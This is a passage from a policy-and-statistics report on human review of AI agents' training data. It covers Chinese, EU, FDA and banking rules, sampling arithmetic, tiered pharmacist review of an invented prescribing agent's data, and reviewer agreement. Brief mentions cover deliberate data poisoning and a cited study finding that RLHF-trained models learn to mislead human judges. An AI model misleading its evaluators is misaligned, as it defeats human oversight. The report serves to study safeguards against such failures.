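The minimum for safety data is also much lower in the final standard than in the draft. The draft set it at 30% of annotated fine-tuning data. The final standard recommends at least 3% of all annotated data, with at least 200 items for each main risk. Only safety items need individual approval, so a developer that includes just the recommended minimum might have people approve 3% of items individually and check a sample of the rest.

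### Specialist and synthetic data

The rules closest to the hospital's problem are in the third standard, GB/T 45652-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025). The standard requires developers who collect fine-tuning data for a specialist field to follow that field's rules. They must also set up a way to check the data for false statements, hidden misleading content and fabricated or altered material, and deal with whatever they find. A dose based on the wrong measure of kidney function is one such false statement.

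Developers that train on AI-generated data must assess the risk of hallucination (plausible but made-up content) and remove false information that could mislead the new model. They must also record an identifier for the data, when they obtained it, and the provider and version of the AI service that generated it. These records would help a developer trace a hidden trait to the model that generated the data.

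But the standard doesn't require a person with knowledge of the field to do this checking. It only recommends obtaining specialist data that an industry body or recognised third party has certified. To assess compliance, an inspector samples at least 10% or 1,000 of the developer's collection records. The inspector checks that they include findings about errors and the action taken, so a developer that checked its data poorly but documented the check well could pass.

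### The 4,000-item test

GB/T 45654 also tests the training data as a whole. An assessor from the company or an outside body randomly selects at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text, images or audio, and checks them by hand. At least 96% must pass. Software then checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of those items must pass. In GB/T 45652, which uses the same figures, an item passes if it is free of safety-risk content. The test therefore measures only safety as the standard defines it, and an item that contains a wrong dose can pass.

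The threshold is also generous for clinical work, since it allows up to 160 failures in a sample of 4,000. Suppose the hospital submitted its 10,000 trajectories, including the 100 that confuse eGFR with creatinine clearance, and the assessor treated every wrong dose as a failure. The sample would contain about 40 of those 100, so the dataset would pass comfortably and the error would remain for every patient it affects. A sample of this size gives a good estimate of the overall failure rate, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a rare error or correct it.

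### How binding are the Chinese standards?

GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies are not automatically required to follow. The 4,000-item test is in an appendix labelled "for reference", so its figures are part of a suggested assessment method. The binding text behind the standards is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. Its article on annotation requires clear rules, training for annotators and sample checks of accuracy, but not full review.

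GB/T 45654 is formally voluntary, but officials can use it when they register and test services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, so a company that wants to launch a public chatbot has a strong reason to comply. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft it, which suggests that large developers consider at least its basic demands workable. In its note on the State Administration for Market Regulation text, however, CSET questions how far officials can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

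These rules may not apply at all to a prescribing agent that only hospital staff can use, because the standard defines a generative AI service as one offered to the public. The hospital could still adopt the parts that suit it, such as keeping annotators and reviewers separate, and apply the item-by-item rule to doses instead of political content.

### Which uses does the EU treat as high-risk?

The EU's AI Act is binding law. Most of its duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the high-risk duties but keeping the basic wording on errors in training data.

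A system is high-risk if the Act's Annex III lists its purpose. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, pricing life or health insurance, selecting job applicants, deciding who can receive public benefits, and helping a judge to research and interpret the law. An agent that reviews loan applications would therefore usually be high-risk, while one that drafts contracts for a law firm usually would not. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk under conditions it sets out. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system and must register it. National authorities can ask to see the documentation.

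AI also counts as high-risk when it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside assessment of that product. Software that informs treatment decisions generally needs such an assessment under the EU's medical device rules. The invented hospital's agent would probably be high-risk if a company sold it for preparing prescriptions. The 2026 amendments clarify that a component does not serve a safety function merely because it helps users or makes a service more efficient, but it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone's health.

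The position for medical products could change again. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where product laws already give at least equal protection, and it can then limit the matching duties in the AI Act, including those on training data. EU lawmakers have already moved machinery to a separate regime, under which the Commission is to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules.

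### What must EU providers do about training data?

Article 10 sets the main duties. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data for training, validation and testing must be relevant to the system's purpose and representative enough for it. They must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". The Commission's summary, which has no legal force, omits this qualification and describes the data as free of errors. The qualification matters because no provider could guarantee that thousands of trajectories contain no mistakes.

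Providers also need suitable data management practices. These must cover where the data came from, how they were annotated, labelled and cleaned, what the provider assumes they measure, and any gaps that would prevent compliance. Providers must look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and take steps to reduce them. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and must reflect the setting where it will work.

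These group requirements could be more useful for the prescribing agent than the general requirement on errors. If a dataset gave the wrong dose for every older, lighter patient on rivaroxaban, it would be hard to defend as suitable for a hospital with many elderly patients, however low its overall error rate.

Other provisions add protection around the data:

- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where relevant, this includes measures against data poisoning and against tampering with pre-trained components.
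- Article 17 requires a quality management system. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the part on data, under which providers need procedures for collecting, labelling, filtering and storing data and for any other operation on them before the system goes on the market.
- Annex IV lists the technical documents a provider must keep. In the European Union's *Annex IV* (2024), these include, where relevant, the origin of the training data, how the provider obtained and selected them, the labelling procedures and the methods of cleaning.

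The Act covers supplied trajectories more clearly than reinforcement learning. It defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. A finished set of 10,000 examples clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a simulated hospital or the program that grades an agent's attempts does. A provider could argue that a grader is software, not data, even if it contained a wrong dosing rule. The duties on accuracy and quality management would still apply, but they don't specify who should read the rule.

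### Does EU law require human review before training?

The EU AI Act contains no express duty for a person to approve training data. The provision people are most likely to cite for such a duty is Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, resist the tendency to rely on their output automatically, override that output and stop the system. A pharmacist who checks each draft prescription could help to meet this requirement without seeing any training data.

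Article 14 also explicitly requires people to check individual items in some cases. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. Article 10 has no comparable requirement for training data. It mentions annotation and cleaning only as examples of operations that a provider's practices must cover, and software can do both.

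The argument for an implied duty rests on the words "to the best extent possible". The hospital's 10,000 trajectories are few enough for people to read. If the provider left a serious dosing error in the data that a pharmacist could have found, a regulator might reasonably ask whether it had done its best. The provider would also have to describe in the technical documents how it labelled and cleaned the data, and saying that it asked another AI model could be a weak answer if nobody had checked that model's judgement on doses.

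This supports a duty to use effective checks more than a duty to review all the data. A provider might comply by having pharmacists write rules for high-risk drugs, run those rules on every trajectory and read the flagged cases. For prescribing, a provider probably could not show that its data were suitable without involving experts, but the Act does not specify how much the experts must read. Technical standards may eventually narrow that choice.

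There is time to settle the question, because the European Union amendments delay the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The loan agent would come under them first and the prescribing agent eight months later. Lawmakers gave the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as reasons for the delay. The same dates apply to the oversight rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

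Systems already on the market when the duties begin can get a grace period as long as their design does not change significantly. Developers retrain agents often, and if retraining on new trajectories changed an agent's design significantly, the provider would have to comply in full, including with Article 10. Otherwise, an agent trained on unreviewed data could stay on the market.

### US medical devices: explain the reference standard

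The FDA regulates software as a medical device when its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, with exclusions for some tools whose reasoning a clinician can check independently. If the prescribing agent counted as a device that needed FDA authorisation, its maker would have to submit evidence that it was safe and effective. FDA guidance describes the evidence reviewers expect. The guidance is not binding, but a company that ignores it risks questions, delay or refusal.

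In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance covering the whole life of an AI-enabled device, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Under its section on data management, companies should explain how they established the reference standard (the best available determination of the correct answer), how uncertain it is, and how they handled unclear or missing results. If clinicians supplied the answers, the company should give their number, qualifications and instructions, and explain how it combined their judgements. It should also report how much the judgements varied between clinicians and when the same clinician judged a case again.

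Under the draft, the company would also describe its annotators' expertise and training, how it checked the consistency of their work, and how it resolved disagreements. These details are closer to what the hospital needs than the Chinese examination in laws and software. A maker that used general annotators to approve anticoagulant doses would have to say so, and an FDA reviewer could ask why.

Still, the draft lets the company choose the method. It doesn't require clinicians to inspect every training item or set a minimum number of reviewers. It is stricter about test data than training data in one important respect, because the company should keep the test data separate and show that they are independent. That makes sense for an agency that judges finished devices. A good independent test could reveal bad training data indirectly if it included enough patients like the 82-year-old woman.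 Even when final, such guidance would only recommend these steps.

Retraining a model after authorisation may require a new submission, since a significant change to a device normally needs one. US law allows a company to avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes changes in advance. Under the FDA's final guidance from August 2025, a plan should describe the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The method should cover how the company will collect and manage new data, what will trigger retraining, which parts of the model may change, how the company will evaluate the result, and how it will release the update.

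Suppose the hospital's pharmacists correct the agent's drafts for six months and the company that makes the agent wants to train on those corrections. Its plan could require two pharmacists to confirm each corrected dose, and a third to settle disagreements, before any record is used for training. The FDA does not require this arrangement, but once it has authorised a plan, the company can make the described changes without a new submission only if it follows the plan. The review steps the company chose would then have legal consequences. Of the rules discussed here, this one gives developers the clearest way to make review before training an enforceable commitment.

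### Banks: guidance that stops short of agents

Banks have long had rules for checking models, because a faulty credit or pricing model can cause losses and unfair treatment of customers. In the United States, the best-known was the model risk guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. In April 2026, those agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with revised guidance, which covers the development, validation and monitoring of conventional models but not generative or agentic AI.

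The guidance is not binding even for the models it covers. For a loan agent based on a language model, a bank has to rely on its general risk management and decide who should review the training trajectories. Other laws still apply to the agent's decisions. For example, if the agent learned to treat applicants differently because of their race or sex, fair-lending law would apply even if the bank had reviewed the data carefully.

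From December 2027, a bank that provides an AI agent that assesses creditworthiness in the EU would have to meet the AI Act's training data requirements. Under Article 17, a bank that follows EU rules on internal governance already meets most of the Act's quality management requirement, but it must still meet the Act's rules on risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. This exemption does not cover Article 10, so the bank would still have to keep its training data as free of errors as possible.

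### The rules compared

| Rule | Legal force | Data covered | Full review or sample | Reviewer qualifications | Proof demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard that officials can use in registration and testing | Training data for public generative AI services | Every safety item; a sample of each functional batch; at least 4,000 items per data type in the assessment | Training and an examination; reviewer and annotator must differ | Annotation rules, training records, review logs and test results |
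| China, GB/T 45674-2025 | Recommended standard | Annotated data for generative AI | Every safety item, with the batch discarded above 5% failures; samples of functional data | Training and an examination; no professional licence | Names, times, findings and both versions of each correction |
| China, GB/T 45652-2025 | Recommended standard | Pre-training and fine-tuning data, including specialist and synthetic data | Error checks on specialist data, by a method the developer chooses | No professional licence | Sources, errors found and action taken |
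| EU AI Act, Articles 10, 15 and 17 and Annex IV | Binding from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems | Neither specified; as free of errors as possible | None specified for data review | Data management procedures and technical documents on origin, labelling and cleaning |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from the same dates | None; it covers the system in use | Does not apply to training data | Two competent people for certain biometric matches | Design that allows people to oversee, override and stop the system |
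| FDA lifecycle guidance, January 2025 draft | Non-binding recommendations | Training and test data for AI-enabled medical devices | Neither specified | Company should describe annotators' expertise | Reference standard, instructions, disagreement and how the company resolved it |
| FDA guidance on change control plans, August 2025 | Non-binding, but a company must follow its authorised plan to avoid a new submission | Data for planned retraining | Set by the company in its plan | Set by the company in its plan | Data methods, retraining triggers, tests and update procedures |
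| US bank model risk guidance, April 2026 | Non-binding | Data for conventional models; generative AI and agents are outside its scope | None for agents | None for agents | None specific to agents |

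## When should a person check every item?

A person should check every item when a mistake could seriously harm someone, software can't reliably find it, and later tests would probably miss it. If any of these conditions isn't met, a random sample or an automated check may be enough. The law mostly leaves this choice to developers. Manufacturers have long faced a similar choice, and much of the arithmetic for deciding how many items to check comes from their methods for inspecting goods.

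### Why the name of the field is a poor guide

Tasks within one domain can carry very different risks. In medicine, an agent that learns to send appointment reminders on the wrong day will waste people's time, while one that learns a wrong dose could cause a serious bleed. If a hospital decided to review all medical data in full, its pharmacists would have to read the reminders as well as the doses. Tasks in finance also vary, from looking up a branch's opening hours to turning down loans.

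Sorting items by type of task works better but can still mislead. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the prescription renewals in its Doctronic pilot as "routine, guideline-based" administrative work. The invented rivaroxaban request looks just as routine, but the usual dose is no longer right for the patient.

The Utah pilot allows the AI to renew a prescription but not to issue a new one, handle controlled drugs or change a treatment plan. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic narrowed the pilot further to 191 commonly prescribed drugs and excluded all injectables for safety. These limits apply to the AI in use, but a developer could sort training data by the same features, such as the drug and whether the dose changes.

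### What should decide the level of review?

| Factor | Favours full review | Favours a sample | Favours no routine human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if the agent learns the mistake | Serious or hard to reverse, such as a bleed | Moderate, and someone can put it right | Trivial, such as a duplicate reminder |
| Checking by software | Software can't tell right from wrong | Software finds most faults | Software can settle whether the item is correct |
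| Source | New contractor, or a new model generating the data | A source with a short record | A source with a long, steady record |
| Novelty | New drug, tool or guideline | Familiar task with some variation | Same task as in many earlier batches |
| Later tests | Unlikely to reveal the defect | Likely to reveal it if it is common | Almost certain to reveal it before anyone uses the agent |

A reliable automated check can make full human review unnecessary even when the possible harm is serious. If a rule catches the eGFR mistake, for example, a pharmacist has to check the rule and some of its results, but not every dose. No such rule can determine whether a frail patient should still be taking an anticoagulant, so a person would have to read those cases.

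A developer can also reject a source before anyone reviews individual items. China's State Administration for Market Regulation has a standard for generative AI services that requires developers to sample each source before and after collecting from it. They must exclude the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". A hospital could screen contractors the same way by asking each one for a trial batch and checking it for wrong doses.

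Testing the agent after training reduces the need to review the training data only if the tests include the patients whom a mistake in the data would affect. A developer that will test its agent on 200 older, lighter patients taking anticoagulants can tolerate more uncertainty about the data than one that will test on only two such patients. Even with a good test, the developer finds the mistake late and has to trace it back to the data and retrain the agent.

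### A rule for a single item

A simple rule combines most of these factors. A person should review an item when

p × d × L > c

where

- p is the chance that the item contains a defect;
- d is the chance that the reviewer catches a defect if there is one;
- L is the loss if the defective item enters training;
- c is the cost of reviewing the item.

A person should check an item when the loss that the review can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of the review. Suppose a trajectory involving an anticoagulant has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault, a pharmacist would catch 80% of such faults, and leaving one in would lose £5,000. Reviewing the trajectory would then prevent an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × £5,000 = £80, so a £10 review is worth doing. For an appointment reminder with the same 2% chance of a fault, a 95% chance of catching it and a loss of £20, the benefit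 is only 38p. These figures are invented, but the two benefits are so far apart that fairly large errors in the estimates would not change which is greater.

The reviewer's competence also matters under this rule. If a reviewer with no pharmacy training could recognise only one wrong dose in ten, the benefit of reviewing the anticoagulant trajectory would fall from £80 to £10, which is no more than the review costs.

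The statistician W. E. Deming derived a similar rule for factories, which Papadakis explains in an article on industrial inspection. The rule is to inspect either every item or none. If all the items in a batch have the same p, d, L and c, then reviewing is worthwhile for all of them or for none.

Deming's rule assumes a stable process that the manufacturer monitors continuously, so the manufacturer already has a good idea of p, the fraction of items that are defective. A hospital that has just received 10,000 synthetic trajectories doesn't have a good idea of p, and a sample is useful to it mainly because it gives information about the unread ones.

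### Where the rule fails

The rule treats each item as if it caused its own separate loss, but a model learns from the whole dataset. One wrong dose among 10,000 trajectories may have no effect on the agent, while 100 examples of the same mistake could teach it to overdose a whole group of patients. Removing any one of the 100 might make no difference, so someone applying the rule to them one at a time could conclude that each review was worthless and leave them all in.

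The rule works better when applied to a group of items that could teach the same mistake. Reading 100 trajectories about older, lighter patients on anticoagulants would cost £1,000 at £10 each. If there were a 5% chance that the group shared a dosing error, and an agent that learned the error would cause £500,000 of harm, the expected loss would be £25,000. A pharmacist would only need to notice the error in one trajectory to find it in the rest.

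Defects in agent data often have a shared cause. A model that gets a dosing threshold wrong will probably get it wrong in every trajectory it generates. Some of the tables in ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), an earlier edition of the main international standard, assume that faults occur randomly and independently, which is a poor assumption for synthetic data. When faults share a cause, the first few reviews are more valuable than the rule suggests, because each fault found helps reviewers find others, but later reviews are less valuable once a programmer has written a check for the fault.

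Isolated mistakes are harder to find, but the agent is less likely to learn from them. Deliberate poisoning is an exception, since an attacker can choose a few examples that do a lot of damage.

L is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on how many patients the agent will serve, whether a pharmacist will check its drafts, and how soon anyone would notice a pattern of wrong doses. The hospital can instead work backwards. With p at 0.1%, d at 80% and c at £10, the two sides are equal when L is £12,500, so the hospital only has to judge whether leaving in a fault could plausibly cost more than that. Money is a poor measure of a permanent injury, though, and a hospital might reasonably read every example that could lead to one, whatever the result of the calculation.

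Finally, d can fall as the workload grows. According to an ASTM standard on metal coatings, one reason to sample is that inspecting every item can be so tiring and boring that it leads to errors. A pharmacist who reads 10,000 similar trajectories may catch fewer faults in each than one who reads 1,000.

### What can a sample find?

*What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces early use of the method to the testing of bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left the US military with none, but shipping untested bullets could have been disastrous in battle. Reading a trajectory doesn't use it up, so the only reasons to sample training data are the cost and time of reading everything.

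The size of the sample depends on how rare the defect is. If a fraction p of the items is defective, the chance that one randomly chosen item is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that n items are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one defect, this second figure has to be no more than 0.05. Solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At a defect rate of 1%, n is 299. At 0.1%, it is 2,995. A quick approximation is 3 ÷ p, so confirming a rate of one in a million would take a sample of about three million.

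The formula assumes a very large supply of items and a reviewer who recognises every defect. For a batch of 10,000, the hospital would need smaller samples, some only slightly smaller and others much smaller, as the table below shows. If the reviewer catches only 80% of defects, the sample has to be larger, rising from 299 items to 373 at a defect rate of 1%.

| Defective items in a batch of 10,000 | Sample size from the formula | Sample size needed in this batch | Chance that a sample of 299 finds at least one |
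|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 299 | About 290 | 95% |
| 50 | 598 | About 580 | 78% |
| 10 | 2,995 | About 2,590 | 26% |
| 1 | 29,956, more than the whole batch | 9,500 | 3% |

Suppose the developer has corrected the eGFR mistake, but ten other dangerous trajectories remain among the 10,000. A pharmacist who reads a random 299 has only about a 26% chance of finding any of them. If the sample contains none, it supports only the conclusion that the defect rate is below about 1%, which would still allow up to 100 dangerous trajectories in the batch.

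The number of failures allowed matters as much as the size of the sample. China's 96% pass mark allows 160 failures in a sample of 4,000 items. A dataset with 3% faulty items would almost always pass, one with 4% would pass about half the time, and one with 5% would almost always fail. The test therefore distinguishes 3% from 5% very well, but it gives a developer no reason to do better than 3%.

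The same Chinese standard is much stricter about personal information. An assessor again draws at least 4,000 items, but every sampled item containing personal information must have the person's consent or another legal basis. Because no failures are allowed, a dataset in which 0.1% of items broke this rule would fail about 98% of the time. If the hospital likewise allowed no dangerous doses in its sample, a sample of 4,000 would expose at least one of the ten dangerous trajectories more than 99% of the time, and the batch would fail. Under the 96% pass mark, those ten trajectories could never cause it to fail.

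*Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, describes the ideal test as one that accepts every batch within the defect limit and rejects every batch beyond it. Only inspecting every item achieves this, and only if the inspectors make no mistakes. If ten of 10,000 trajectories contain a dangerous dose, a pharmacist who reads them all and catches 80% of dangerous doses will still miss two on average.

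### Look hardest where the danger is

A sample is more useful if the hospital first groups the trajectories by risk and then samples each group separately, which is called stratified sampling. Suppose all ten dangerous trajectories are among the 400 that involve anticoagulants. A pharmacist who read 103 of those 400 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the sample came from the whole dataset, the pharmacist would have to read about 2,590 trajectories for the same chance. Reading all 400 would take far less time than that and might find all ten.

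A small, dangerous group also needs a much larger share of the sample than its size alone would warrant. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), a standard that has since been withdrawn, describes stratified samples in proportion to the size of each group. Proportional sampling makes sure that no group is left out, but in the hospital's case, a total sample of 299 would include only about 12 anticoagulant trajectories.

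The hospital can also vary the review by type of fault. The Department of Defense standard calls a defect critical if it is likely to create hazardous or unsafe conditions, major if it is likely to make the product fail or become much less useful, and minor if it has little practical effect. Under another US military specification, *MIL-DTL-51400A(EA)*, inspectors check every item for critical characteristics and reject the whole batch if a single item fails. They check only a sample of items for the other characteristics.

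For prescriptions, a pharmacist would check the drug, dose, allergies, interactions and kidney function in every high-risk trajectory, but check the wording of the agent's summary only in a sample. This is quicker than reading everything closely. It works best for faults that show up in a few known places. It is less suited to trajectories in which the agent reaches the right dose by a method it shouldn't repeat, because someone has to follow the agent's steps to notice the problem.

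### When should review become stricter?

The right level of review may differ from batch to batch. NIST quotes Harold Dodge, a founder of acceptance sampling, who wrote in 1942 that inspection should increase with the importance of the items inspected and decrease as the quality of the supply improves.

The Department of Defense turned this into fixed rules for tightening and relaxing inspection. Inspectors began with normal inspection and moved to tightened inspection if two batches failed within five consecutive batches. They returned to normal after five batches in a row passed. If five batches failed under tightened inspection, they stopped accepting batches until the supplier corrected the cause. A supplier could qualify for lighter inspection after at least ten accepted batches with few defects, provided production was steady.

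The current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), keeps the idea of switching between levels and adds a procedure for skipping randomly chosen batches from reliable producers. It is meant for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process, so a buyer with several producers has to apply it to each separately. A hospital that buys a single dataset of 10,000 trajectories has no such series. Skipping a batch of its dosing data would also be hard to justify, because that batch might be the first to contain a new mistake.

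For agent data, particular events are often better triggers than a count of failed batches:

- **New source.** A new contractor has no record, and neither does a new version of the model that generates the trajectories. The hospital should review the source's first high-risk batch in full and sample the rest separately from other sources.
- **Changed tool or guideline.** If the laboratory system starts to report a different measure of kidney function, trajectories that were once correct may teach the wrong step. The hospital has to recheck data it has already approved as well as new data.
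- **Failed batch.** The developer should have someone read the whole batch, or should find the cause, fix it and submit the batch again.
- **Incident.** If the deployed agent drafts a dangerous dose, the developer should search all the data used to train it for similar cases and have a pharmacist read every one.

Relaxing review requires more evidence than tightening it, and can be slow. In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, which concerns decisions in use and not training data, physicians were still reviewing every case after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare. The plan was for them to check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives a different account of the second phase, describing real-time review for the first 250 patients and later review for the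 next 1,000.

The pilot's early figures also show that the apparent defect rate depends on who judges. In the first five months, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first had asked for more information, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. A hospital that wanted 95% agreement before relaxing its checks would therefore have to decide beforehand whose judgement counted. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data.

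Some reviews may always have to cover every item. Deming hoped manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting every item, but in several of the factory examples Papadakis analysed, full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

### Three tiers for the prescription agent

The invented hospital could divide its 10,000 trajectories like this:

| Tier | Trajectories | Number | Review before training |
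|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafts for high-risk drugs such as anticoagulants, any change of dose, and patients with poor or unknown kidney function | 1,500 | A pharmacist checks every trajectory |
| 2 | Repeat prescriptions for other drugs at an unchanged dose | 6,500 | Software checks every trajectory, and a pharmacist reads a random 299 from each of two sources |
| 3 | Referrals that software can confirm, such as a request for a drug that isn't on the patient's list, where a delay would do little harm | 2,000 | Software checks every trajectory, with no routine human review |

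The 82-year-old woman's trajectory would fall into the first tier because of the drug, even though the request was routine and the dose hadn't changed. Pharmacists would read about 2,100 trajectories in all, roughly a fifth of the dataset.

The sorting has to rely on the records the tools returned, because the agent's summary could be wrong, as it was in the rivaroxaban trajectory. If the record lacks a weight or a recent blood result, the trajectory should go into the first tier by default.

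The second-tier sample is also a test of the sorting. If a pharmacist finds a dangerous dose there, the hospital's list of high-risk drugs or patients is probably incomplete, and every trajectory involving that drug should move up to the first tier. If both samples are clean, each source could still have a defect rate just under 1%, or about 30 faulty trajectories out of 3,250. That many would be easier to accept for a skin cream than for a heart drug. If the hospital couldn't accept them, it would need a larger sample or a longer list of drugs or patients for the first tier.

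The third tier needs care too. Sending away a patient who has run out of epilepsy medicine could be dangerous, even though the agent prescribes nothing, so referrals for drugs like that belong in the first tier.

For reinforcement learning, the hospital would apply the same tiers to tasks, because the trajectories don't exist yet. A pharmacist should check every dosing rule in the grader, whichever tier the tasks belong to. One wrong rule can affect thousands of attempts, so L is high, and there are far fewer rules than trajectories, so checking them all takes little work.

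### Does full review delay useful systems?

Checking every item can delay a useful agent, and the delay can harm patients. According to the Stanford article, the Utah pilot is meant to help people who struggle to renew prescriptions, for example because their area has too few clinicians. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States result from people not taking their medicines, and he attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting prescriptions. Pavelle has an interest in a high figure, and the figure doesn't show how many deaths an AI service would prevent. Still, hospitals should consider the harm from delaying a good agent as well as the harm from using a bad one.

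The delay depends on how much of the data people have to read. If two pharmacists each checked 20 trajectories a day, they would need 250 working days, or about a year, to read all 10,000. Under the three-tier plan, they would need just over ten weeks. The developer could shorten the wait further for patients with simple requests by training first on the approved second and third tiers while the pharmacists finish the first. Software would send every high-risk request to a pharmacist in the meantime. This routing is essential because an agent that has never seen an anticoagulant example may still try to draft an anticoagulant prescription.

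There is little direct evidence on whether review requirements favour large firms, but it is a reasonable concern. A large firm can spread the cost of pharmacists, written rules and checking software over many products, while a small firm has to cover it with one. Strict early review hasn't kept companies out of Utah, though. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers pilots there by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

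Requiring review of every item would put small firms at a greater disadvantage. With tiers, a small firm can limit its costs by limiting what its agent does, much as Doctronic did by restricting its list of drugs. A firm that began with 50 low-risk medicines might have only a few hundred trajectories in the first tier, and could add riskier drugs as it became able to afford the review. Until then, leaving those drugs out would be safer than training on examples that no pharmacist had read.

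## How reliable are expert reviewers?

Expert reviewers usually agree about clearly good or bad work, but are much less reliable on borderline cases and convincing mistakes. Physicians who graded medical answers for OpenAI disagreed on more than a fifth of cases. In an experiment with mammograms, even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when software suggested the wrong answer. The calculations for the invented hospital assumed that a pharmacist catches 80% of dangerous doses, but a real hospital would have to measure the actual rate.

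### Agreement and accuracy

The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, the share of items on which two reviewers reach the same verdict. Suppose two pharmacists separately review the same 100 trajectories and each rejects ten. If they both reject four of the trajectories and both approve 84, they agree on 88%.

That sounds good, but two people who each approve 90% of items will often agree by luck. They would both approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the items by chance and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82%. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

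κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the pharmacists, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. At least one pharmacist rejected each of 16 trajectories, but both rejected only four of them, so kappa is low. If each had rejected half of the 100 trajectories, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for three or more reviewers. Researchers often call values above 0.6 "substantial" and above 0.8 "almost perfect", but these labels are conventions and don't indicate what is safe for patients.

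Neither measure shows whether the reviewers are right. Two office workers could agree perfectly while both wrongly approving the rivaroxaban trajectory. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found signs of such shared mistakes when students judged whether computer programs worked. The students' verdicts correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with the results of thorough testing (0.49).

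To measure reviewers' accuracy, a developer needs items with known answers. It can plant errors among ordinary trajectories and count how many each reviewer catches and how many sound trajectories each wrongly rejects. A few planted errors give only a rough estimate. If a pharmacist catches 16 of 20 planted errors (80%), the true rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. Catching 80 of 100 narrows the range to about 71% to 87%.

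### How often do physicians agree?

The largest body of evidence on expert grading of AI output comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote rubrics for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, most of which were synthetic. Physicians also judged models' answers against 34 standard criteria covering topics such as emergency referrals. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of those judgements.

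Although each physician only had to mark one criterion as met or not met, the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, nearly all of which had two graders. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Kappa was therefore roughly 0.36, not much higher than for the two pharmacists in the example.

Most of the variation in physicians' verdicts depended on the particular case, and neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the criteria explained much of it. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation, so removing a few bad graders would hardly have reduced disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the votes of seven outliers, disagreement fell by just 0.06 percentage points.

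Some of the disagreement may arise because individual reviewers are inconsistent. No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding between normal and cancerous tissue, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

OpenAI put more work into settling disagreements for *HealthBench Professional*, a later test built from clinicians' own chats. Three or more physicians wrote and adjudicated each rubric over three phases. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system tested on it, reports that OpenAI cut 15,079 conversations down to 525 cases, and that answers written by physicians scored only 0.437. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the score does not measure everyday medical competence. But it suggests that one expert's answer can fall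 well short of what a panel of experts expects, which is a reason to review an expert's demonstration before treating it as correct.

### How often do people agree about agents' failures?

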